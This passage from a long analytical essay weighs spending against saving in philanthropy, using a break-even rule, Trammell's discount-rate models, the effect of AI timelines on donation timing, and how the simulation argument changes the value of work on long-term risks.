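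The argument's weakest premise is that a false alarm does little harm, and its author has doubts about this. If the pivotal time is a few decades away, a movement that has used up its money and political capital will have little left for it. The author is less worried about a pivotal time a thousand or a million years away, since little of what we save would last that long and people would have plenty of time to rebuild.

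A reader objected that spending money on a false alarm also gives up the growth it would have earned. The problem is worse if later generations reason the same way, because each will spend what it has and nobody will build up a large fund. The author also admits that the argument doesn't establish how low the credence can go before we should stop acting on it.

### A break-even rule

We can get a rough answer by assuming that influence is close to zero outside pivotal times. We need four quantities:

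- p is the credence that the present is pivotal.
- G is the factor by which the fund grows while we save.
- S is the chance that the fund survives with its purpose intact.
- c is the chance, if the present is not pivotal, that a pivotal time comes at the end of the saving period and the fund's trustees recognise it.

Let h be the good that one unit of money does at a pivotal time. Spending a unit now has an expected value of p × h. If we save it, it does good only if the present is not pivotal, the fund survives, and the trustees recognise a pivotal time when the saving period ends. The expected value of saving is therefore (1 − p) × c × S × G × h. The h cancels when we compare the two, and we should act now if

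p/(1 − p) > G × S × c.

If we save for 50 years, with 5% annual growth and a 2% chance each year of losing the fund or its purpose, the fund grows about 11.5-fold (G) and has a 36% chance of surviving (S), so G × S is about 4.2. If c is 5%, we should act now only if our credence p is above about 17%. If c is 0.1%, p only has to be above about 0.4%. These inputs and those in the table are only illustrations.

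| Years of saving | Yearly growth | Yearly chance of loss | c | G × S | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2% | 5% | 4.2 | 17% |
| 50 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 4.2 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 8.9 | 31% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.9 | 4% |
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.6 | 3% |
| 200 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 304 | 23% |

The product G × S × c is what we lose from a false alarm divided by what we lose from a missed chance. The argument from false alarms is therefore right that a credence below 50% can be enough to justify acting now, as long as the product is less than 1. With G × S at 4.2, c must be below about 24%. But the worry about a recognised pivotal time in fifty years is also justified, because if one is as likely as not, we should save unless we are at least 68% confident that the present is pivotal.

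The reassurance about distant pivotal times holds only if funds tend to lose money faster than they earn it. With 5% growth and a 2% yearly chance of loss, the expected size of the fund rises by 2.9% a year, so a longer wait makes a false alarm more expensive unless c falls just as quickly. If the yearly chance of loss is above about 4.8%, the expected fund shrinks and the reassurance holds. The rule also becomes unreliable over very long periods because growth can't continue at 5% forever. A billion dollars invested at that rate for a thousand years would be worth far more than everything on Earth.

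A person who thinks the present is unlikely to be pivotal may think the same about any other particular time. Suppose she gives the present and the time fifty years from now each a 0.1% chance of being pivotal. If q is the chance that the trustees would recognise a pivotal time, c is about 0.1% × q. The 0.1% then cancels from the rule, and saving is better whenever G × S × q is more than about 1. With G × S at 4.2, the trustees need only about a one-in-four chance of recognising a pivotal time. So a low credence supports saving only if we expect later people to have opportunities at least roughly as good as ours. If she thinks the present has a 0.1% chance of being pivotal and no later time has even a hundredth of that chance, she should act now.

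Recognising a pivotal time could be difficult. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the economist Philip Trammell doubted that people saving for the long run should spend money on it, since most of the damage would come within a few years and others were willing to pay (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*). He would wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. That may have been sensible, but trustees who have turned down many emergencies for good reasons might also turn down the one they were saving for.

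Two simplifications in the rule favour acting now. First, it fixes the date when the trustees spend, although they could spend whenever they recognise a pivotal time. If they have a 1% chance of recognising one at the end of each of the next five decades, the threshold for p is about 11%, compared with 4% if they can spend only at the end of the fifty years. Second, the rule assumes that money does no good at ordinary times. If it instead does 1% as much good then as at a pivotal time, the threshold in the row where c is 0.1% rises from 0.4% to about 3.6%, because the fund will probably be spent at an ordinary time, when having more money also does more good.

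### How much to spend each year

Under the break-even rule, we should spend either everything or nothing. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, instead asks how to spread spending over time. As MacAskill explains the basic version of the model, the expected good done at a time depends on how much money people spend then, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are, a scale factor that MacAskill calls influence.

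*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 model to analyze the case of a single funder. In the model, r is the yearly return on investments, and δ is the philanthropic discount rate, the yearly rate at which future spending loses expected value because the money might be lost or become useless. The third variable, η, measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish, so that when spending doubles, the good done by one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^η.

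In the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another can't do any more good. A dollar saved for t years grows by a factor of e^(rt), but the discount reduces its expected value by a factor of e^(−δt). If r is greater than δ, spending should therefore rise over time, until diminishing returns exactly offset the gain from waiting. This happens when spending grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η. For the fund to last, the share of it spent each year has to be

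r − (r − δ)/η.

If η is 1, so that each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, the share is δ. A billion-dollar fund with a discount rate of 0.5% should spend $5 million a year, whatever its investments earn. If η is 2 and r is 5%, it should spend about $27 million a year. Steeper diminishing returns favour spending more now, because the fund will be much larger later and extra money will do less good then.

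If η is only 0.5, the formula gives a negative number. Returns diminish so slowly that waiting a little longer is always better, so we would never spend anything. In practice, the case for waiting has to weaken eventually. MacAskill responds to the worry about waiting for ever by arguing that our understanding of the world will improve more slowly at some point, and that every generation we wait leaves less of the future to influence. Both would make further delay less attractive.

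A person who cares equally about all times also gains from the impatience of others. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year and investors value welfare now 2% more than welfare next year. The 7% compensates them for both their impatience and the rising cost of producing welfare, so that cost must be rising by only 5% a year. A philanthropist without this impatience can do about 2% more good for every year she waits. In the same interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell illustrates the point with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of buying the land, so someone who doesn't mind waiting a century can buy the use of the land from then on for about a tenth of the price.

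Some kinds of near-term help can be given as cash, which the recipients could invest themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a worldwide index fund at 7% a year. They would get the same returns as a foundation. If they would rather spend the money on food or a roof, it is hard to see how a foundation helps them by investing it for a century instead. A patient philanthropist can answer that she is saving for people who aren't born yet, but then she has to show that their need will be greater. This objection is weaker against saving to reduce extinction risk, since nobody can hand out that benefit in cash.

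How much a philanthropist should save also depends on other funders. Trammell finds that a patient philanthropist among less patient ones should often invest everything until she is rich enough to influence how the whole cause spreads its spending over time. The others already spend more at the start than she thinks best and will leave too little for later, when her money would do the most good. Relative to what she would otherwise achieve, the gain from investing this way grows without limit as her share of the total money approaches zero. He concludes that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. According to Forethought's short profile *Philip Trammell*, this research motivated the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

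### Estimates of the discount rate

The yearly chance of loss in the break-even rule is a large part of the philanthropic discount rate. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, whose figures mostly date from 2020, calls its own estimates extremely preliminary:

| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
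| Governments seize the money | 0% to 0.05% |
| An institution fails or abandons its purpose | 0.5% |
| An individual stops being an altruist | 10% |
| Opportunities get better or worse | −10% to 10% |

The essay gives an institution's total risk of loss as 0.5% to 2.3% a year, excluding changes in opportunities. The highest figures in its table add up to about 3.75%, though the entries for extinction and AI overlap. Over fifty years, a fund has a 78% chance of keeping its value if the yearly risk is 0.5%, and a 15% chance if it is 3.75%.

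The 0.5% figure for institutions comes from what Trammell called a cursory look at long-lived foundations over the past thousand years, and from an estimate that nations cease to exist at about the same rate. The figure for seizure comes from the stock market records of 23 major countries since 1900. Only two of those countries, Russia and China, took everything from investors. This is little evidence for predicting what will happen to a particular fund over centuries. But a donor can reduce the risk by dividing the money among several funds in different countries, so that no single revolution or change in a board's aims can take all of it.

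A fund can also do harm by sticking to its original purpose. Wiblin and colleagues mention the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original charter limited them to white Christian men. If people's moral views improve, donors should want later trustees to depart from some of their instructions, and counting every departure as a loss makes saving look too risky. But *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* suggests that what looks like moral progress may only be moral fashion, since the societies closest to us in time will seem to us to have the best values. If so, we have less reason to want our successors to decide for us.

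Changes in opportunities could outweigh everything else in the table. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of doing as much good as saving a life fell from about $2,070 in 2012 to $440 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. There may be even more to learn about less well-studied causes. If learning improves opportunities by more than the other risks take away, the discount rate is negative, and the essay concludes that donors should postpone most spending on such causes until the learning slows down.

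*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* proposes another method, which starts from ordinary discount rates and adjusts them for the ways philanthropists differ from other people. This avoids some guesswork, since we can observe what ordinary people do, but the adjustments still require judgement.

The discount rate depends partly on the credence that the present is pivotal. The higher estimates of extinction and AI risk come from people who think something decisive may happen soon. If they are right, saving is riskier and direct work is more valuable. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* notes that if the present is not particularly influential, most estimates of the current rate are far too high. A sceptic should therefore lower both p and the yearly chance of loss in the break-even rule. Both changes favour saving, so the choice is more sensitive to the credence than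 it would be if only p changed.

### If rapid change is coming

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to show how much the best spending rate depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives. If the median date is a decade away, the best plan in the model is to spend 5% of the money a year for that decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't appeared. If the median date is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and around 1% a year after that. Even with the short timeline, spending 5% a year would leave about 60% of the money after ten years, before counting any returns, as a reserve in case the forecast is wrong.

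In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that a belief in rapid change may be a reason to save. They think that philanthropists who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up progress in AI, should also expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. They suggest spending most philanthropic money during the explosion, rather than treating AGI as a deadline for spending. They describe this research as early-stage.

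In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggests large donors might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30–50% would be better, mainly because other donors' money will grow too. Many people who plan to give already hold shares in AI companies. In her example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion grows to $10 billion, but other donors will by then be giving $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share falls to about 1%.

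We can put both views into the break-even rule. Suppose the wait is five years, the fund has a 90% chance of surviving it, and, if the present isn't pivotal, the donor has a 50% chance of recognising a pivotal time at the end. With tenfold growth, G × S × c is 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the donor should act now only if she is over 82% confident that the present is pivotal. If what matters is her share of all funding, which falls from 50% to 1%, G is about 0.02 and the threshold is about 0.9%. The disagreement over what other donors will do therefore changes the threshold about ninetyfold, and is likely to matter far more to this donor than any of the disagreements about priors.

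Carol N's example is extreme because it assumes that the other donors will keep their pledges, give at that pace, and choose the same projects. But it rests on the sound principle that a donor should give when other donors give too little. The same principle leads Trammell to recommend saving. It favors saving if other donors are impatient, and giving now if most of them will become rich later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments on Carol N's post, objects more harshly. He says money saved for the intelligence explosion will do much less good, because by then we may be dead or have lost control, or things may be going well and there will be plenty of money for everything. He also dislikes investing in AI in order to give later, since it may speed up the danger. Carol N replies that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are.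 If so, decisions people make during the explosion could matter more than preventing extinction beforehand, and money would still be useful then. MacAskill and Mowshowitz could therefore agree that a pivotal time is very close but disagree about whether to spend this year, because they expect the best opportunities at different stages of the transition.

### Dividing money between now and later

Spending everything at one time is rarely best, because the best projects usually get funded first. But the threshold rule assumes that the last dollar we spend does as much good as the first. Under that rule, if our credence that the present is pivotal were 1%, we would save everything, because 1% is far below the 17% threshold in the first row of the table.

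If each doubling of spending at a pivotal time does the same amount of extra good, the best plan is to divide the fund in proportion to the chance that each part will be useful. That chance is 1% for the part we spend now and about 1.8% (0.99 × 5% × 36%) for the part we save, so we should spend about 36% of the fund now. Growth doesn't affect the split, because it gives us more dollars but each does proportionally less good. If returns diminish more slowly, so that four times the money does twice as much good, we should spend only about 3% now. The share to spend now depends heavily on how quickly we run out of good projects, but it is more than zero in both cases.

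*Some initial thoughts* reaches a similar conclusion without any evidence about the present. Suppose we can pass money on for at most a thousand years, and the best time to spend it is a particular twenty-year period. Our prior that we live in that period is 1 in 50. This should make us sceptical of anyone who claims we do, but it is high enough to justify spending something now.

A small donor doesn't have to divide her money between now and later. Diminishing returns depend on total spending on a problem, so she can give everything to whichever period has too little. Only a donor large enough to fund much of a field has to worry about using up its best opportunities. So two small donors with the same credence can reasonably do opposite things if one works on a well-funded problem and the other works on one that nobody funds.

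Some spending is useful whether or not the present is pivotal. According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks the best use of money now is often to help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. She agrees, but thinks ordinary grants already do much of this. New organisations need years to find out what works and to earn people's trust, and a donor who has never made large grants will struggle to suddenly give away billions. A commenter on her post adds that preparing for a nuclear winter requires growing test crops and building pilot factories long before anyone needs the food.

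Research is the clearest example of spending that helps whether or not the present is pivotal. If it is, finding out which risks matter most makes this year's spending more effective. If it isn't, the same knowledge helps later trustees recognise a pivotal time, which raises c and makes the saved money worth more. Waiting alone won't produce all of this knowledge. A contributor to the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* suspects that we will be wiser in a year mainly because of what we do during that year, so spending more now would teach us more. If everyone saved and left the research to others, we would lose one of the main reasons for waiting, which is that we expect to know more later.

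Building a movement can also serve both aims, because new members can do direct work now or pass their values and money on. Wiblin and colleagues say that movement building, and taking a well-paid job in order to donate, would look better if Trammell is right. But members don't last as well as endowments. At the 10% yearly rate in the table, half would have left in under seven years, and only about 1 in 200 would remain after fifty. To keep its size, a movement has to recruit at least as fast as it loses people. Helping existing members stay involved may be cheaper than recruiting new ones, since cutting the yearly loss from 10% to 5% helps a movement about as much as an extra five percentage points of annual return helps a fund.

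## What changes if we may be in a simulation

Someone who thinks her time is pivotal may be right, or she may have reasoned badly. She may also be living in a computer simulation, run by people in the future who find this period interesting. If so, her world may have no long-run future for her to influence.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true:

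- Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the most advanced technology that physics allows.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Nick Bostrom assumes that a computer running a detailed enough copy of a brain's processes would be conscious. He estimates that simulating humanity's entire mental history would take at most about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. By these estimates, such a computer could simulate that history in a millionth of a second.

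Let f be the share of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, g the share of those that want to run such simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. The fraction of people with human experiences who live in simulations is then

f × g × N / (f × g × N + 1).

If f and g are both 1% and N is a million, there are 100 simulated histories for every original one, and 99% of people live in simulations. Because N could be far larger than a million, the fraction is close to 1 unless f or g is almost zero.

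Bostrom then says that if a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, our credence that we live in one should be x. In his example, 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects, so if you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. This principle assumes less than the doomsday argument, which treats you as a random pick from everyone who will ever live even though you know which century you are in.

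The argument doesn't establish which of the three claims is true. According to Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence between them, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites estimates of about 20% from Bostrom in 2005 and roughly 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers in 2022. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" rather than a number, and says that a specific figure could suggest more precision than he has. He thinks we lack strong evidence for or against any of the three claims, and that many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, adds that counting simulated worlds isn't enough, because nobody has shown that such simulations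 are possible.

### Why a pivotal time suggests a simulation

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argues that seeming to live at a pivotal time is evidence of living in a simulation. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and he expects our descendants to take a similar interest in the most influential period of their past and to simulate it more often than other periods. He also thinks that work against extinction matters much less in a simulation. He concludes that signs of a pivotal time shouldn't greatly raise our credence that we live at a pivotal time *and* outside a simulation, which is the claim that matters most for action.

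MacAskill gives no figures for this, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose you start with a 10% credence that you live in a simulation, and that half of all simulated periods seem pivotal to the people in them, compared with 1% of ordinary periods outside simulations. Signs that you live at a pivotal time are then 50 times as likely in a simulation as in an ordinary period outside one. Seeing them raises the odds that you live in a simulation from 1:9 to about 50:9, which is a credence of about 85%.

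Now suppose, as in MacAskill's own example, that your prior for living at the pivotal time is 1 in 100,000 if you are outside a simulation, and that people at the pivotal time always see signs of it. You could be seeing the signs for any of three reasons:

- You live in a simulation (10% × 50% = 5%).
- You live at an ordinary time outside a simulation (90% × 1% = 0.9%).
- You live at the pivotal time outside a simulation (90% × 0.001% = 0.0009%).

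These add up to about 5.9%, and dividing 0.0009% by that total gives a credence of about 1.5 in 10,000. When we ignored simulations, the same evidence gave a credence of 1 in 1,000. The new credence is 15% of the old one because you are now only 15% confident that you live outside a simulation.

| Prior of living in a simulation | Share of simulated periods that seem pivotal | Prior of being pivotal if unsimulated | Credence in a simulation after the signs | Credence in being unsimulated and pivotal | The same, ignoring simulations |
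|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 33% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 0.4 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 34% | 6.6 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 9 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 48% | 43% | 84% |

In the fourth row, simulated people are no more likely than anyone else to find their time pivotal, so the signs are no evidence about whether we live in a simulation. We should expect this if simulators always run the whole of history, as Bostrom's argument supposes, because each run then contains the pivotal century exactly once, as the original history does. MacAskill's update requires simulators who run *parts* of history and prefer the decisive ones. Bostrom makes a similar point about unusually influential people, though he calls the reasoning behind it "murky". If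 simulators model only the most interesting individuals in full detail, those individuals have a disproportionate share of human experience, which gives them an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation.

The last row uses Ord's prior of 5%. Someone who already expected a decisive event about now needs a simulation less to explain the signs of one, so her credence that she is unsimulated and living at a pivotal time falls by only about half.

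It is easy to count the same evidence twice here. A philosopher who puts the probability that we are in a simulation at 20% or 25% presumably knows that she lives in an age of fast-improving computers. If she took that into account when she chose her number, she has already made part of the update and shouldn't make that part again.

The possibility of a simulation also weakens the best reply to MacAskill's claim that our evidence can't be strong enough. That reply relied on observations that people in 1520 could not have made, such as the first spaceflight, but simulated people can make them. Suppose no ordinary century outside a simulation looks like ours, so that the 1% in the example becomes zero. We should then be certain that our time is pivotal if we ignore simulations, but with the 10% prior of a simulation, the credence in being unsimulated and pivotal rises only from 1.5 to 1.8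 in 10,000. As long as simulators favour periods like ours, better evidence that our period is special can't raise that credence further.

### Why influence would be small in a simulation

The most obvious reason is that the simulation may not last long. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) points out that simulating detail takes a lot of computation, so many simulations will be limited in space and time. He imagines one that lets a guest from the future attend a party at the turn of the millennium. It might last a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few who are visible from it. A simulated person at the party has no reason to save for retirement and can't help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation includes neither her retirement nor Ethiopia.

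A simulation of all of history would probably also stop before the future became large. In a 2001 reply to Hanson, Bostrom thought simulators would often end a simulation when the people in it were about to become posthuman, since running it would then take much more computing power. In another message that week, Hanson quoted Robert Bradbury's suggestion that simulators might run civilisations through that stage to learn how often they survive it. But once the simulators had their answer, they would have little reason to simulate the next billion years.

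Simulators might also replace a world that ends. MacAskill argues that if they would run another simulation after ours, extending our future wouldn't change the total amount of experience. This assumes that they have a fixed amount of computing power and that the replacement would be about as good. The argument also concerns only the total, so anyone who thinks that new people don't make up for the deaths of existing ones still has a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, based on the billions of people alive now rather than the trillions who might follow.

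People in a simulation might still influence the world outside it. Hanson says they could do so only through whoever is watching, and we don't know who that is or what they want. A fund that prevents a pandemic might make the simulators more interested in our world or spoil the experiment they are running. MacAskill similarly suspects that if we live in a simulation, we are missing some crucial consideration about what to do.

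But some simulations might run for a very long time, and even rare ones could matter. In the worked example, you are 85% confident that you live in a simulation and 0.015% confident that you live at the pivotal time outside one. If only 1 in 5,000 simulations of a decisive period continued into a future as large as the unsimulated one, those simulations would contribute slightly more to the expected value of direct work than the unsimulated case.

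In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives two reasons to doubt that they would contribute this much. First, simulating a vast future takes a vast amount of computing power. A civilisation that runs 5,000 simulations can't give each one a future as large as its own. If it split all its resources equally, each would get at most 1/5,000 of them. Second, a simulated civilisation with a long future might run simulations of its own past. Bostrom's argument would then apply again inside the simulation, and we would more probably be in one of the nested simulations than in the one with the long future.

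### How much the value of direct work shrinks

Suppose direct work achieves nothing in a simulation, while near-term help is worth as much there as it is outside one, since simulated people can suffer too. An 85% credence that we are in a simulation then makes direct work about 6.6 times less valuable relative to near-term help. In Greaves and colleagues' example, direct work did 2,500 times as much good as near-term help, and this adjustment reduces that to about 380 times as much.

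To reverse that result, you would need to be more than 99.96% confident that you live in a simulation. If the signs you see are 50 times as likely inside a simulation as outside one, reaching that confidence requires a prior of about 98%, far above the figures from Bostrom and Chalmers. A fixed credence in living in a simulation reduces the value of direct work by a fixed factor, so direct work is still better if its original advantage was larger than that factor.

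A smaller advantage can disappear, however. For someone with a 10% credence that the risk of extinction will soon fall, the small project from the earlier example was worth about 200,000 lives, compared with 50,000 for near-term help. If that person also has an 85% credence that we are in a simulation, the project is worth about 30,000 lives, so near-term help is better.

The factor of 6.6 is too large if simulations tend to be small. Hanson notes that simulators could save computing power by using simple programs or records from earlier runs to fill in distant people. Such people might not be conscious, in which case sending them medicine would do no good. If only half of the people whom near-term help seems to reach in a simulation are conscious, that help loses value too, and direct work becomes only about 3.8 times worse relative to it. If none of them are conscious, as at the party,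 the possibility of a simulation doesn't change the comparison, because both kinds of spending then matter only outside a simulation.

For the same reason, the possibility of a simulation has little effect on the choice between direct work and saving. If neither achieves anything in a simulation, we should compare them as if we were certain we are not in one. The break-even rule should therefore still use a credence of 1 in 1,000, and a donor who uses 1.5 in 10,000 will save too much.

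### Whether we could be nearly certain

An argument by the philosopher Teruji Thomas could produce the near certainty needed to reverse the result. In his summary of Thomas's 2021 paper *Simulation Expectation*, Harris explains that Bostrom's argument makes us only as confident that we live in a simulation as we are that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. Thomas asks us to suppose that we are *not* in a simulation, and to estimate how many simulated people there will be, on average, for each unsimulated person in a world that resembles twenty-first-century Earth. He proves that this expected ratio is a lower bound on the odds that we live in a simulation, if living in such a world is almost all the relevant evidence we have.

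Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million simulations of this century. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated versions of this century is then 10,000 to 1, so the probability that we are unsimulated is at most about 1 in 10,000. In Greaves and colleagues' example, direct work would then do at most a quarter as much good as near-term help.

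A 1% chance that we are in a simulation doesn't seem unreasonably high. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates a roughly 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he thinks there is about a 75% chance that at least thousands of them will run, which makes the overall chance about 45%. Most of these simulations might have nothing to do with the past, but if just one in 45 of the futures with these simulations contained a million simulations of our century, that would be enough for the 1%.

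Carlsmith replies that we don't have to accept such a high expected ratio. Suppose you have 50% credence in a world without simulations and 50% in a world with 1,000 simulated people in your position for every unsimulated one. If you reason by self-sampling, your chance of being unsimulated in the second world is 1 in 1,001. So if you learned that you were unsimulated, your credence in the second world would drop from 50% to about 0.1%. The expected ratio would then be only about 1 to 1, which fits with a credence of about 50% that you live in a simulation.

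To be nearly certain that you are in a simulation, you would have to be 50% confident in the world with many simulations even assuming that you are unsimulated. The expected ratio is then 500 to 1, and your credence in a simulation is 99.8%. Self-indication gives this answer because it multiplies the weight of the world with many simulations by 1,001. Carlsmith defends self-indication and says it plausibly favours the hypothesis that a rich civilisation with a special interest in people like us is simulating us. Anyone who accepts self-indication may therefore find it hard to keep their credence in a simulation as low as 10%.

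Carlsmith also separates two versions of the simulation argument. The first treats empirical claims, such as how powerful future computers will be, as very likely. It can seem unstable, because if we live in a simulation, our observations may be evidence only about the simulated world, not about the computers outside it. Bostrom answers that if we live in a simulation, his third claim is already true, and if we don't, we can take the evidence about computers at face value. Carlsmith prefers a version that doesn't need this evidence. Its conclusion is only that *if* most observers of a certain kind are simulated and we are of that kind, we are probably simulated too, because the rest of what we observe is about as likely either way.

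Carlsmith's version implies that if we are not in a simulation, there will almost certainly never be many simulations of people like us, either because our descendants fail to develop the technology or because they decide not to use it in this way. If failure is the more likely of the two, the value of direct work falls by more than a factor of 6.6, because the future it was meant to protect is also less likely.

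Thomas's result also depends on what we count as evidence. In Harris's example, our world seems to be more than ten billion years old, and simulators would hardly run billions of lifeless years to make their simulation realistic. Very few simulated people share our situation if our evidence is that the world really is that old, but simulated people can share it if our evidence is only that it *looks* that old. Harris says this raises complicated issues, and until someone settles them, and settles which ratio we should expect if we are unsimulated, Thomas's argument gives us reason to take a very high credence seriously, but we don't have to adopt one.

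### Advice for people who may be simulated

Hanson argues that even a small probability of living in a simulation should affect our decisions, because we should average over all the worlds we might live in. He advises caring less about others and living more for today. He also recommends being entertaining, taking part in pivotal events, and keeping the famous people around us happy, in case one of them is a visitor who would end the simulation if bored. He suggests trying to keep an interesting event from finishing, since the simulation might end when the event does.

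Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who started to change their life because they might be in a simulation "would be a mad loony". In his FAQ, he says more mildly that Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go but are weak, and that others partly outweigh them. He recommends brushing your teeth and being kind to people and animals, as you would if you were certain you weren't in a simulation.

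Hanson's advice is for people with ordinary preferences, including the wish to go on living. It is less useful to someone who wants to do the most good for everyone. If the simulators would replace our world with a similar one, keeping the simulators entertained mainly changes which people exist.

Greene worries that running simulations ourselves might cause our own simulation to end. If simulated people could simulate others, who simulated others in turn, the demand for computing power would grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate such a program.

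Greene's example is Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Greene gives a value of 1 to seeing the results, −1 to deletion and 0 to leaving the program alone. A simulated Margaret has the same reasons as the original, so they will probably make the same choice. If Margaret decides to run the program, she should conclude that millions of simulated Margarets exist and that she is probably one of them. Greene therefore thinks she should leave the program alone.

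He thinks something similar applies to a whole civilisation, because scientists would not run an experiment with even a small chance of destroying the world. If they had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, they would have continued only if its benefits were extreme.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* uses this risk to defend the second of Bostrom's claims. Any civilisation that can run simulations of conscious people will be unsure whether it is simulated itself, so it has a selfish reason not to run them. Unlike giving up nuclear weapons, this doesn't require an agreement with anyone else. If nearly all advanced civilisations reason like this, there are few simulations and we are probably not in one. If this argument persuades someone to lower her prior from 10% to 1%, her credence that she lives in a simulation should be about 34% after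 she sees the signs, as in the third row of the table.

But the argument has to persuade almost every posthuman civilisation. If only one in a thousand ignores the risk and runs a million simulations, there are still 1,000 simulated histories for every original. Simulators could also avoid nesting by ending each simulation before the people in it could build their own. Greene objects that a civilisation with this policy should suspect that its own simulators have the same one. That suspicion might deter a cautious civilisation but not a reckless one. MacAskill's update requires short simulations of this kind, covering decisive periods.

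### The plainer explanation

MacAskill doesn't put much weight on the idea that we live in a simulation. He calls his argument a special case of the point that if you seem to be living at the most influential time ever, "probably something funny is going on". He is reluctant to become much more confident that he lives in a simulation when he could instead conclude that some of the arguments for a pivotal time aren't very strong.

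The figures in the worked example don't support this preference. They give a 5% chance that we are in a simulation and see the signs, and a 0.9% chance that we are at an ordinary time outside one and see them, which makes a simulation more than five times as likely an explanation. Faulty reasoning is the more likely explanation only if the prior of a simulation is below about 2%, or if more than about 5.6% of ordinary times seem pivotal. The second condition is easy to believe, since MacAskill called his 1% estimate of that share conservative.

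Choosing the plainer explanation doesn't restore the case for direct work, though. If 20% of ordinary times seem pivotal to the people living in them, the credence in a simulation falls from 85% to about 22%, but the credence in being unsimulated and pivotal also falls, from 1.5 in 10,000 to about 1 in 26,000. Most of that second fall occurs because, with false alarms so common, the signs are weak evidence of anything. Ignoring simulations altogether would raise the figure only to 1 in 20,000.

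These calculations all assume that a donor should count only what her own act causes. But if simulated donors reason as she does and make the same choice, she may have reason to count what they achieve too. For this reason, Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, thinks simulations greatly strengthen the case for near-term help.

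## One agent's causal effect, or the effect of all who decide alike

Expected value takes into account both how likely a possibility is and how much our acts would matter if it were true, so the disagreement that Tomasik raises is not a choice between acting on what is probably true and acting on the case in which our acts matter most. A possibility in which nothing we do matters adds nothing to the expected value of any option, however likely it is. Tomasik cites Michael Vassar's remark that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his acts matter a great deal if he is right. This is good advice if the patients lose nothing by following it, but if each of them gives up a day with his family to act like Napoleon, those lost days count against it.

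Simulated donors also have something to lose, because near-term help can still do good in a simulation. How much that matters depends on whose choices a donor counts. If a billion simulated donors reason as she does and give to the same charity, she might count only the good her own gift does, or the good all their gifts do.

### Three ways to judge a choice

Philosophers usually explain the difference with Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A powerful predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

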